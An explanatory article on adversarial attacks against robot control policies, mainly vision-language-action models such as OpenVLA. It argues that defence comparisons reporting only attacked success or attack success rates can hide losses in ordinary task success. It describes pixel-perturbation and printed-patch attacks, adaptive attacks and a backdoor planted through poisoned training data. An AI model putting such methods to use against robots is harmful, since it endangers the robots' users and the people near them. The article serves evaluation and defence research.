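# Adversarial robustness and ordinary task success in robot policies: why results under attack can hide a worse robot

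## What do clean success and attacked success measure?

A robot policy is a learned program that turns a robot's observations into its next movement. Like other learned image systems, policies that work from camera images are vulnerable to carefully chosen changes to the image, which can make the robot freeze, drop what it holds or reach for the wrong object. Researchers call such a change an adversarial attack. A policy is adversarially robust to the degree that it keeps doing its task under attack. Engineers can make a policy more robust, often by training it further on attacked images, but the retrained policy also has to work when nobody attacks it.

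Clean success is the share of episodes (single attempts at a task) in which the policy completes its task with no attack present. Attacked success is the same share measured under a stated attack. A defence can raise attacked success while lowering clean success, and someone who reads only the attacked figure will miss the loss.

### Policies and the closed loop

Much of the recent work concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs). These policies are built on a large pretrained model and map camera images and a written instruction, such as "open the middle drawer of the cabinet", to robot actions. The review *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025) uses the term only for systems that generate control commands directly, which excludes a language model that just picks from a set of ready-made skills.

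Many studies of attacks use OpenVLA, an open-source model. It has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 970,000 robot demonstrations (*OpenVLA*, 2024). A visual encoder converts the image into numerical vectors, a small network called a projector converts those vectors into input for a language model, and the language model produces the action much as it would produce words. In *AttackVLA*, a benchmark of attacks on these models, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe an action for a typical arm as seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its orientation and one for how far it is open. OpenVLA selects each of these values from 256 steps.

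One action moves the arm only a little, so the robot queries the policy repeatedly. In this closed-loop control, each action changes the scene, and the policy chooses its next action from a new image of that scene. A policy's mistake therefore affects its later inputs, unlike an image classifier's mistake on a single photograph. If the policy sends the gripper two centimetres too far to the left, it changes every image it will receive for the rest of the episode, and it may soon face arrangements that were not in its training data.

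Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, give this a mathematical form. Take some reference controller as a yardstick. Let $\epsilon_k$ be the distance between the action the policy takes at decision $k$ and the one the reference would take from the same state, and let $\delta_k$ be the distance between the state the robot has reached and the state the reference would have reached by then. Under smoothness assumptions,

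$$\delta_{k+1} \le \alpha\,\delta_k + L\,\epsilon_k ,$$

where $L$ bounds how strongly an action moves the state and $\alpha$ bounds how much an existing gap can grow in one step. Starting from no gap and applying this $K$ times gives

$$\delta_K \le L \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \alpha^{K-1-k}\,\epsilon_k .$$

If $\alpha$ is above 1, early errors count most. With illustrative values of $\alpha = 1.1$ and twenty decisions, an error at the first decision counts about six times as much as the same error at the last. This is only an upper bound, and a policy that corrects its own errors will do better.

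*Beyond Patch Removal* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct measurement. The researchers attacked OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned variant of OpenVLA that issues actions in batches of eight, in simulation. They then removed the attack and let the policy continue with clean images for the remaining time. After the attack had influenced five batches, about two seconds of movement, the robot finished only 36.2% of episodes on a set of long tasks. It finished 95.7% after a meaningless random pattern of the same size, and 87.0% after errors as large as the attack's but pointing in one arbitrary direction. The attack had steered the robot into positions that were unusually hard to get out of. No object had left the workspace, and in every observed failure the robot ran out of steps.

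### Scoring an episode

The step limit is therefore part of what "success" means. Wu and colleagues ran their tests on LIBERO, a simulated benchmark that most VLA studies use and that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *LIBERO*, built for a different purpose, the study of robots that learn one task after another. Each LIBERO task has a goal made up of conditions on the objects, such as "the bowl is on the plate" or "the drawer is open". The simulation ends once every condition holds, and the episode counts as a success. If the step limit arrives first, it counts as a failure. There is no partial credit for a robot that grasped the bowl and dropped it a centimetre from the plate. (An automatic checker can also misjudge an episode, which matters when evaluators have to set a pass mark.)

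VLA studies mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. The step limits below come from *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026).

| Suite | What distinguishes its tasks | Example | Step limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Two identical bowls; only the location tells the robot which one to move | Put the bowl that stands between plate and ramekin on the plate | 220 |
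| Object | A different object to pick up and place each time | Put the alphabet soup in the basket | 280 |
| Goal | The same objects in the same layout, with a different goal each time | Open the middle drawer of the cabinet | 300 |
| Long | Longer tasks that mix all of these demands | Put the book in the back compartment of the caddy | 520 |

Some papers call the Long suite LIBERO-10. A common test runs 50 episodes per task, or 500 per suite and 2,000 in all. On that test, the model in *NF-VLA* (2026) completed 1,967 episodes, or 98.35%.

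When clean success is this close to 100%, a small drop can mean a large relative increase in failures. If a defence lowered that model's clean success by two percentage points, it would add 40 failures to the existing 33, and the robot would fail more than twice as often.

### Small changes everywhere, or a visible patch

The studies use two main kinds of attack on the camera image. One changes every pixel slightly. Li and colleagues write the altered input as $\hat{x} = x + \delta$ with $\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the attack budget. The budget usually caps the change to each pixel value. These values run from 0 to 255, so with a budget of 4/255 an attacker can change a value of 120 to anything from 116 to 124. A person would hardly notice, but the attack in *Attention-Guided Patch-Wise Sparse Adversarial Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) stayed within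 that budget and pushed success close to 0% on some LIBERO suites. The attacker needs a way to alter the image after the camera has captured it.

An adversarial patch works the other way round. The attacker may change the pixels inside a small region as much as they like, and must leave the rest alone. The patch in the experiment by Wu and colleagues measured 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image. Patches are often garish and easy to spot, but an attacker can print one and leave it where the robot works, with no access to the robot's computer. (Attackers can also tamper with the written instruction, as Puthumanaillam and colleagues did.)

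Wang and colleagues attacked a real robot arm running OpenVLA with a printed patch. They mounted the patch, 18 centimetres square, on a rigid support facing the overhead camera, and ran each of two tasks 50 times with it and 50 times without. The robot put a bottle of ranch dressing into a pot in 72% of trials without the patch and 12% with it. It moved a toy tiger from a red bowl to a grey one in 58% of trials without the patch and 8% with it.

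Drops of that size are far larger than chance would explain. It is less certain how much of the damage came from the optimised pattern, because the comparison did not test a harmless board in the same place. OpenVLA can be sensitive to that sort of clutter. On the Long suite in simulation, Wu and colleagues measured 54.2% clean success for the original OpenVLA, 24.2% with a patch of random content and 0.8% with the adversarial patch. The random patch alone accounted for more than half of the total loss.

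### The four cells

The robot in that experiment had no defence. To judge a defence, evaluators must measure both the undefended and the defended policy, each clean and attacked, which gives four success rates. *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports all four for OpenVLA-OFT on the Long suite, each from 500 simulated episodes. The attack put patches in the views of both the robot's cameras. The defence was adversarial fine-tuning, in which the developers trained the finished policy further on inputs altered to make it fail.

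| | Clean success | Attacked success |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended policy | 93.2% | 10.0% |
| Defended policy | 92.6% | 85.2% |

The two columns give the two quantities on which everything else rests:

- **Clean cost** is the clean success of the undefended policy minus that of the defended one. Here it is 93.2 − 92.6 = 0.6 percentage points.
- **Attacked gain** is the attacked success of the defended policy minus that of the undefended one. Here it is 85.2 − 10.0 = 75.2 percentage points.

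A 0.6-point drop in clean success is three episodes in 500, too few to distinguish from chance. The defence seems to reduce clean success very little, if at all, on these figures.

In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues took the changes that fine-tuning had made to a policy for the Spatial suite and added them, without further training, to a separate policy for the Goal suite. The Goal policy's attacked success rose from 22.2% to 87.2%, but its clean success fell from 97.2% to 93.0%. Without an attack, it failed in 35 of 500 episodes, up from 14.

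The lower right cell also depends on which attack the evaluators chose. The 85.2% comes from a fixed attack, in which the researchers optimised the patches against the undefended policy and then showed the same patches to the defended one. This is a mild test because fine-tuning has changed the policy, and patches made for the old version may miss the new one's weak points. In an adaptive attack, the attacker optimises against the defended policy itself. When Zhang and colleagues did this with as many optimisation steps as before, attacked success on the Long suite fell from 85.2% to 43.8%, and the attacked gain shrank from 75.2 points to 33.8. On the Goal suite, attacked success fell less, from 96.2% to 85.4%.

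Clean success doesn't depend on which attack the evaluators choose, but attacked success is measured under one particular attack, and a stronger one could lower it further. For example, the adaptive attack above optimised the patch for each camera separately, so patches designed to work together might reduce success more.

### What an "attack success rate" counts

Many papers report an attack success rate (ASR) instead of attacked success. ASR is the share of attacked episodes in which the attacker achieves their goal. Papers differ in how they define that goal and in which episodes they count.

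*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) defines "attack success rate" as the share of all episodes that fail, whatever the cause. With no patch in view, OpenVLA has an average rate of 23.5% on LIBERO and 46.3% on the Long suite, because the model fails that often by itself. An ordinary, harmless patch raises the average to 39.5%. The paper reports these baselines beside its results, so readers can allow for them.

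Puthumanaillam and colleagues use a much stricter test. They keep only the episodes in which the policy could complete the normal task and could also reach the attacker's goal when told to directly. In those episodes, the attack succeeds only if the robot fails its own task and completes the attacker's, such as putting the bowl on the plate instead of the stove. Their ASR for OpenVLA is 91.8%. But the model could reach the attacker's goal when told to in only 69.4% of episodes, so the attack redirected the robot in at most about 64% of all episodes.

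Attack success is also measured in other ways. Li and colleagues report three rates: how often the robot fails for any reason, how often its arm stays frozen throughout, and how often it carries out a whole sequence chosen by the attacker. They warn that the any-failure rate depends partly on clean performance, since it includes failures the attack didn't cause. *SABER* (2026) subtracts the success rate under attack from the baseline success rate and calls the difference ASR.

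These choices can reverse a ranking. In the printed-patch experiment, the any-failure rate is 88% for the bottle task and 92% for the tiger task, so the attack looks stronger on the tiger task. Subtraction gives 60 points for the bottle and 50 for the tiger, which makes the attack look stronger on the bottle task. The tiger task has the higher any-failure rate because it is harder even without an attack. A patch with no effect would have scored about 42% on it, against 28% on the bottle task.

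When a paper counts any failure as a successful attack and computes the ASR over all episodes, attacked success is 100% minus the ASR, and the results fit directly into the four cells. An ASR from the subtraction method can also be converted if the paper gives the baseline. An ASR that counts how often the attacker's goal was achieved can't be converted, because a robot that fails to do what the attacker wanted may still have failed at its own task.

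## How can results under attack improve while the robot gets worse?

In an invented example, a developer has a policy with 95% clean success and 10% attacked success, and is choosing between three defences. The policy scores 80% clean and 60% attacked with defence X, and 94% clean and 58% attacked with defence Y. Defence Z stops the robot as soon as it switches on, so the robot never completes a task. The developer runs each of 100 starting arrangements once clean and once under attack, so each percentage is also a number of episodes.

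X lowers clean success by 15 points and raises success under attack by 50, while Y lowers clean success by 1 point and raises success under attack by 48. Out of 100 clean episodes, the robot fails 20 with X and 6 with Y. Those 14 extra failures outweigh X's two extra successes per 100 attacked episodes, unless the robot is attacked most of the time. Yet X ranks above Y on every usual robustness measure that distinguishes them.

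| Measure (invented figures) | Undefended | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean success | 95% | 80% | 94% | 0% |
| Attacked success | 10% | 60% | 58% | 0% |
| Gap: clean minus attacked | 85 points | 20 points | 36 points | 0 points |
| Retained share: attacked divided by clean | 11% | 75% | 62% | undefined |
| ASR among episodes solved when clean | 89% | 25% | 38% | undefined |
| ASR for an action the attacker chose | not given | not given | not given | 0% |

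Attacked success is the least misleading of the measures. X does complete two more attacked episodes than Y, and the figure's only flaw is that it leaves out the other 100 runs. The remaining measures use clean performance, or seem to, and they make X look even better.

### The gap and the retained share

X's gap is 16 points smaller than Y's. Two of those points come from its higher attacked success, and the other 14 come from its lower clean success. The gap shrinks whether a policy gets better under attack or worse without one. Its size alone doesn't show which happened, and even Z, which does nothing, has a gap of zero.

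*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) gives a toy example from image classification. The inputs are points on a line divided into stripes with alternating labels, each stripe as wide as the attack budget. A classifier that has learned the stripes perfectly makes no errors on clean inputs, but an attacker can always push a point into the next stripe, so it is always wrong under attack. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right half the time, with or without an attack. Because its answer doesn't depend on the input, the gap between its clean and attacked accuracy is zero.

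Other researchers divide instead of subtracting. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) defines a "performance drop rate" as 100% minus the retained share. *Robust Onion* (2026), which tests object detectors on degraded images, favors the ratio because it is independent of absolute performance, so researchers can compare models and datasets that start from different levels. This argument has some merit, since a loss of 20 points is worse for a policy that starts at 40% than for one that starts at 95%.

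The same independence is also what goes wrong when the ratio is used to choose a defence. If a defence halves both clean and attacked success, the retained share stays exactly where it was. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2020), in *Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training*, point out that an untrained classifier guessing at random would score a perfect 1. (Tests on simulated walking robots include a useless policy with a high retained share.)

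The retained share is attacked success divided by clean success, so it can rise even when a policy only gets worse. Suppose Y's developer retrains it badly, and it loses 14 clean successes, all in episodes that it already failed under attack. It now scores 80% clean and 58% attacked. Its retained share has risen from 62% to 72.5%, although the robot does no better in any episode. More generally, Y's retained share rises whenever fewer than 62% of the lost episodes are ones it could complete under attack. This is probably common, since a weakened policy should first lose the tasks it only just managed, and an attack can easily spoil those too.

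Something like this shows up in real results. Grachev, LaRocque and Moured (2026), in *How Much of Your VLA is kNN*, built a policy that looks up the stored demonstration frames most similar to the robot's current situation and blends the actions that followed them, without learning a controller. They compared it with nine VLAs on LIBERO and on LIBERO-Plus, which alters things like the camera angle, lighting and object layout. The same arithmetic applies here, although these changes are disturbances rather than attacks.

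| Policy | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Gap | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup policy | 91.7% | 82.4% | 9.3 points | 89.9% |
| π0.5 | 97.7% | 85.5% | 12.2 points | 87.5% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.5% | 82.6% | 14.9 points | 84.7% |

The lookup policy had the smallest drop of all the policies tested, and the paper's abstract reports that drop. But π0.5 scored higher than the lookup policy both with and without disturbance. The clearest case is MolmoAct2, which does as well as the lookup policy under disturbance and has a larger drop only because it does better without disturbance. π0.5's three-point lead on LIBERO-Plus could be chance, since those scores come from 420 task variants, but its six-point lead across 2,000 ordinary episodes could not be.

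The pattern also occurs under real attacks. *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026) compares medical image classifiers under an attack that changes every pixel slightly in a single step. The ABMIL model kept 31% of its clean performance and ZACH-ViT kept 23%, but ZACH-ViT had the best average rank of all the models under the attack. ABMIL had a weaker clean score on most of the datasets.

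### Attack success among solved episodes

An any-failure ASR includes failures that the attack didn't cause, so many researchers use a conditional ASR. They count only the episodes that the policy completes clean, and measure the share of these that it fails under attack. If every episode a policy completes under attack is one it also completes clean, X fails 20 of its 80 clean successes under attack, for a conditional ASR of 25%, and Y fails 36 of its 94, or 38%. The conditional ASR is then 100% minus the retained share, so it has the same fault.

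Counting only the tasks the robot would complete without an attack is a sensible way to measure an attack on one policy, because it shows how likely the attack is to turn success into failure. It works less well for ranking defences. *Toward a Generalized Defense Across Sparse, Continuous, and Structured Parameter Attacks* (2026), which deals with tampering with a model's stored parameters, computes attack success rate (ASR) on the inputs that each defended model classifies correctly. Its stated reason is to make defences with different clean accuracies comparable. I think this makes them less comparable, because each defence gets its own test set, and a defence that makes the model misclassify difficult inputs even without an attack is not tested on them.

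In *MAGMA-Bench*, Bernat, Grard and colleagues (2026) found this problem in agents that plan missions for one or more robots. They ran each mission without a disturbance and then again with one, such as a user interrupting with a more urgent request. They then computed the share of missions completed in the first run that the agent also completed in the second. Under interruptions, a small fine-tuned model retained a larger share than either of two frontier models, but it had a lower success rate than one of them, GPT-6.1-SOL. They therefore warn that readers must consider the retained share together with the success rate, because the share counts only missions that the agent completed without a disturbance.

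Evaluators could instead score X and Y on a fixed set of episodes, the 95 that the undefended policy solves. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) recommend a fixed set in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, though for comparing kinds of attack rather than defences. If all the attacked successes fall within those 95 episodes, X fails 35 of them (37%) and Y fails 37 (39%), so X's lead shrinks from 13 points to 2. That's an improvement, but the new figure is attacked success on a different scale, and it still doesn't show X's loss of clean success.

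So evaluators have to report clean success as well, whichever denominator they choose. *VCR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for video classifiers, lists the ASR beside the defended model's accuracy on clean and attacked videos. Puthumanaillam and colleagues also report clean success separately, over all episodes.

### A defence that stops the robot

Z also scores perfectly on the last row of the invented table, because a robot that never moves will never perform the particular action an attacker wants.

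Li and colleagues found a real defence that behaves like this. They planted a backdoor in OpenVLA by tampering with its training data, so that a certain object and a certain word together made the robot carry out a sequence of actions chosen by the attacker. With no defence, the attack succeeded in 75% of episodes on average. They then put a protective sentence in front of every instruction to restrict the model to its normal tasks. The attack success rate fell to 0% on all four LIBERO suites, but so did clean success. The next best defence against the attack, a language model that screened the instructions, only reduced the attack success rate to 55%. Someone comparing the defences by attack success rate alone would therefore have chosen the one that disabled the robot.

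Less extreme cases than Z are easier to miss. *SAGE* (2026) compares ways of cleaning poisoned training data for image classifiers. In one setting, clean accuracy fell to 56% with a filter called Deep k-NN, while the ASR dropped from 30% to 20%, which would look like modest progress on its own. For defences that refuse suspicious inputs, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) suggests plotting how clean accuracy falls as the threshold for refusal gets stricter. Z, which refuses everything, is at the far end of that curve.

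### How much can an attacked score hide?

An attacked score does put some limit on the clean loss. Write $c_u$ for the clean success of the undefended policy, $c_d$ for the clean success of the defended one, and $a_d$ for the defended policy's attacked success. If the attack never helps the policy, then $c_d \ge a_d$, and so

$$\text{clean cost} = c_u - c_d \le c_u - a_d .$$

For X the limit is 95 − 60 = 35 points, and for Y it is 95 − 58 = 37. The actual costs are 15 and 1. A reader who knew only the attacked scores would have no way to tell which defence was the expensive one. If a defence reached 90% under attack, at most 5 points could be hidden, while at 30% the figure would be 65. (Where a paper leaves out the undefended clean score too, a reader can put 100% in its place and get a looser limit.)

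The same result follows from a formula in Mahmood, Nguyen and colleagues (2019), in *Buffer Zone based Defense against Adversarial Examples in Image Classification*. Let $p$ be the undefended clean accuracy, $\gamma$ the clean cost and $\alpha$ the ASR among inputs that the defended model gets right when clean. Accuracy under attack is then $(p-\gamma)(1-\alpha)$, and the total fall from $p$ is

$$\delta = \gamma + (p-\gamma)\,\alpha .$$

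Neither term can be negative, so $\gamma$ is at most $\delta$. X loses 35 points in total, 15 to the defence and 20 to the attack. Y loses 37, with 1 to the defence and 36 to the attack. Because nearly equal totals can be made up of such different losses, Mahmood and colleagues compare defences on $\delta$ together with clean accuracy. Their own defence kept the ASR below 11% but lowered clean accuracy by 11 to 18 points.

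Weak attacks limit the possible drop in a robot's clean score more tightly than strong ones do. In the Long-suite experiment by Zhang, Yang and colleagues, the score against the fixed patches means the clean score fell by at most 8 points (93.2 − 85.2). The score against the adaptive attack, 43.8%, shows only that the drop was below about 50 points. The actual drop was 0.6 points. If a paper reports several attacks and no clean score, the highest attacked score gives the tightest limit, for physical robots as well as simulated ones.

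But the assumption is also most likely to fail when attacks are weak. It holds by definition for a classifier facing the worst attack within a budget. Zhang, Xing and colleagues note that error under attack is never below clean error, since the attacker can leave the input unchanged. Robot evaluators, however, run one specific attack, which may be far from the worst, and a patch always changes the image because it covers part of it. A weak attack may sometimes move the arm somewhere useful.

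A policy can also score higher under attack by chance. If its true success rate is 80% with or without a harmless patch, and evaluators run 50 episodes with the patch and 50 without, the score with the patch will be at least 8 percentage points higher in about one comparison in five.

In *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) report results for which the limit fails. They fine-tuned OpenVLA's visual encoder on images with adversarial patches, then tested the policy with a patch of random noise. On the Object suite, clean success was 88.0% before the defence and 82.7% after it. With the noise patch in view, the defended policy scored 84.0%. The limit would therefore put the clean cost at no more than 4.0 points, but it was 5.3. The defended policy's two scores differ by 1.3 points, somewhat more than the reported spread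 of either score over repeated runs (0.7 and 0.9 points). The difference could still be chance, or training on patched images might have made the policy slightly better at handling them. With their optimised patch, the limit is 46.6 points, which holds but is too high to be informative.

### Losses inside an average

Even a reported clean score can hide a loss on one task if it is an average over several. In the invented example, suppose the developer tests ten tasks and the undefended policy succeeds 95% of the time on each. With defence Y, it succeeds 97% of the time on nine of them and 67% on the tenth. Average clean success falls by 1 point to 94%, as before, but success on the tenth task falls by 28 points. Someone who bought the robot for that task would see it fail 33 times in 100 instead of 5.

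The loss on one task can be as large as the average drop times the number of tasks, plus the total gain on the others. Here that is 10 × 1 + 9 × 2 = 28 points. The same average drop can therefore hide a larger loss on one task when a benchmark has more tasks. Over the 40 tasks in the four LIBERO suites, an average drop of one point could hide a 40-point loss on a single task, even with no gains on the others.

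Xu and colleagues describe their defence's effect on clean performance as minor, a rise of 1.6 percentage points in the average failure rate. But clean failures rose by 5.3 points on the Object suite, 3.8 on Spatial and 0.9 on Long, and fell by 4.1 on Goal. On Object, the failure rate rose by nearly half, from 12.0% of episodes to 17.3%. Each suite's figure is also an average over ten tasks.

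## Why might resisting attacks cost ordinary skill?

Some researchers think a model has to give up ordinary skill to resist attacks. Others blame the loss on too little training data, networks that are too small, or training methods that could be better. A robot developer could remove a loss that comes from training by using better methods or more data, but if the loss comes from the task itself, the developer can only decide how much to accept.

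Most of the theory is about image classifiers, so it uses accuracy instead of task success. Clean accuracy corresponds to clean success and robust accuracy to attacked success, except that robust accuracy is defined for the worst change the attack budget allows instead of for one particular attack.

### What adversarial training optimises

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters $\theta$ to make the average loss small. The loss $L(x,y;\theta)$ measures how badly the model does on an input $x$ with correct answer $y$. For a robot policy that learns from demonstrations, $x$ could be a camera image and $y$ the demonstrator's action. The objective is

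$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(x,y;\theta)\big].$$

Adversarial training puts an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

For each training image, the computer searches for the change $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. It then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on that altered image, and repeats. The search is slow, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues say adversarial training takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

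The second objective doesn't reward skill that works only on the unaltered image. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on a clean image and 0.9 on the worst altered version, and model B has losses of 0.5 and 0.8. Model A is better by the ordinary training objective, but B is better by the adversarial one, even though its clean loss is five times as high. Clean loss can't exceed worst-case loss, so adversarial training limits it indirectly. But two models with the same worst-case loss score equally on the adversarial objective, however much their clean losses differ.

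Developers can mix clean images into the training, but clean accuracy still fell when Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) did this in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

To explain the fall, Tsipras and colleagues built a classification problem in which no training method could avoid it. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The input has one reliable feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, where $d$ is large, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

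With $p = 0.95$, as they use, and illustrative values of $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 is centered 0.03 from zero with a standard deviation of just 0.01, so its sign matches the label about 99.9% of the time. Together, the weak features predict the label better than the reliable one, so ordinary training will produce a classifier that relies on them.

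An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta = 0.06$ can move the mean of each weak feature from 0.03 to −0.03, and the average of the weak features then gives the wrong label 99.9% of the time. The same attack can only lower the reliable feature from 1 to 0.94, so a classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without an attack.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that this conflict applies to every classifier for the problem. Write $q$ for the clean error rate. If clean accuracy is at least $1-q$ and the attacker's budget is at least $2\eta$, then

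$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,q .$$

With $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, the figure the paper gives. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%.

Counting cases shows where the 19% comes from. Out of 10,000 clean inputs, the reliable feature is wrong in 500. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must get at least 400 of those 500 right. In other words, when the reliable feature and the weak ones disagree, it follows the weak ones at least 80% of the time. The attacker then reverses the weak features in all 10,000 inputs. In 9,500 of them the reliable feature is still right, and these inputs look exactly like the clean ones in which the features disagreed. The classifier follows the weak features at least 80% of the time here too, and gets at most 1,900 right. (It can reach 1,900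 only by making all 100 of its clean mistakes on the original 500, and in that case it gets none of the remaining 500 attacked inputs right.)

A developer who accepts 95% clean accuracy can use the reliable feature alone and reach 95% robust accuracy. Giving up four points of clean accuracy can thus add at least 76 points of robust accuracy. More training data wouldn't remove this tradeoff, because the theorem holds even when the data distribution is known perfectly.

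The argument's weakness is that its distribution is invented. Tsipras and colleagues did find similar behaviour in simple linear classifiers of handwritten digits. As they let the classifier use more weakly predictive pixels, its clean accuracy rose and its robustness fell. The theorem doesn't establish whether a robot's camera images have this structure.

### Setting the exchange rate

Even without knowing the cause of the loss, a developer can control its size. Zhang, Xing and colleagues split the error under attack into two parts:

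$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}} .$$

The ordinary error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of clean inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that it gets right when clean but that an attacker can push across a nearby decision boundary, where the classifier's answer changes. Boundary error therefore equals the gap between clean and attacked performance under the worst attack in the budget.

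Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each part:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(f(x),y) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L(f(x),f(x'))\Big].$$

The left term rewards correct answers on clean images. The right term penalises any difference between the model's answers to the clean and altered images, whether or not either answer is correct. The weight $1/\lambda$ sets how much clean accuracy the developer will trade for stability.

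Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a network at ten different weights on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The last column below shows the robust accuracy gained from the previous row divided by the clean accuracy lost.

| Weight $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust points gained per clean point lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | |
| 0.2 | 89.6% | 37.7% | 6.4 |
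| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 2.7 |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 0.7 |

Later gains in robustness sacrifice more clean accuracy than early ones. A developer who chose the weight by robust accuracy alone would pick 5, and the final step up to that weight would lose 3.5 points of clean accuracy to gain 2.4 points of robust accuracy. A loss of clean accuracy can grow this way during development without anyone noticing.

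The rate also depends heavily on the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, clean accuracy fell by only about a quarter of a point over the same range of weights, while robust accuracy rose by 4.6 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because digits are easier to classify. A developer therefore can't assume that a rate measured on photographs applies to a robot arm.

None of this proves that the loss is unavoidable. The split into two errors applies to any classifier, including one that makes neither error.

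### Classes that lie far apart

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues argue that a classifier that is both accurate and robust exists for ordinary image datasets, because different classes are far enough apart. If every cat image differs from every dog image by more than twice the amount an attacker can change, no altered image could have come from both a cat image and a dog image.

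They checked this by finding, for every training image, the nearest image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The figures below show the smallest distance in each dataset.

| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Smallest distance between differently labelled images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7 |
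| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 7 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3 |
| Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The ratio has to be at least 2, and all four datasets pass. (For the last two, this required leaving out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images.)

Separation is enough for a classifier to be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to attacks smaller than $r$, half the smallest distance between classes. Suppose the classifier gives every image the label of the class with the nearest member. A clean image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from every other, so the classifier labels it correctly. An attacker who moves it by less than $r$ leaves it closer to its own class than to any other, so the label stays the same.

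This result doesn't apply to Tsipras and colleagues' example because the classes in it overlap. The bell curves extend indefinitely, so any combination of weak features can occur with either label, and the reliable feature is sometimes wrong. Their attacker also needs a budget large enough to move the typical input of one class to that of the other. Yang and colleagues point out that the usual budgets on real images are much smaller than this.

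Nobody could build their classifier, though, because it needs the distance to every possible image of a cat, including ones nobody has photographed. With only the training images, the rule becomes "copy the label of the nearest training image", which has no such guarantee on new images.

The argument is also weaker for robots because a robot's correct action changes gradually as an object moves. Two almost identical images can therefore require slightly different actions, with no gap between them. The difference is often harmless, but the right moment to close the gripper may depend on a few pixels. Patches weaken the argument further, because Yang and colleagues measured distances for small changes spread over the whole image, while a patch can change the pixels it covers from black to white. If a patch hides the only part of the scene that distinguishes two situations, no policy can tell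 them apart from that image.

### Too little training data

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, adversarial training may miss it because high accuracy on the training images doesn't fully carry over to new ones. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained adversarially on CIFAR-10 had 99.8% clean accuracy on the training images but 83.5% on new ones. Ordinary training gave 93.8% on new images.

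*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that adversarial training raised a network's robust accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network labelled every training image correctly, both clean and attacked, so it was large enough to do both, and the two goals did not conflict on the training set.

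In one constructed example, a shortage of data is the only possible cause of the loss in ordinary accuracy. The correct answer is a staircase, so any input near a whole number should give that whole number. Nearly all inputs are exact whole numbers, and a few lie slightly to one side. A straight line fits the whole numbers perfectly and is only slightly wrong on the others. With few training points, ordinary training finds this line, which also works for whole numbers missing from the training data. Robust training requires the model to give the same answer on both sides of each training point, so the model must fit flat steps. It has no examples showing the height of the missing steps, so it does worse on them than the line does.

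The robust method learned a poor staircase from 40 training points but a nearly correct one from 25,000, when its error on clean inputs fell below that of the ordinary method. Because a computer can solve this mathematical problem exactly, Raghunathan and colleagues can rule out a failure of the training algorithm. They also found a remedy that doesn't require more labelled data. They used the ordinary model to label 1,000 extra points and trained the robust model on those as well, which removed most of the loss in performance on clean inputs.

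The evidence from real images is less clear. More data should shrink the loss in clean accuracy if a lack of data causes it, but some loss should always remain if the task causes it. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, the loss shrank as the subsets grew, and they extrapolate that enough data would eliminate it. Tsipras and colleagues had found the opposite trend, with adversarial training helping clean accuracy when data were scarce, mainly on MNIST, and hurting it when data were plentiful. Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the difference on MNIST to a better starting point for their training, but that doesn't settle the question for CIFAR-10.

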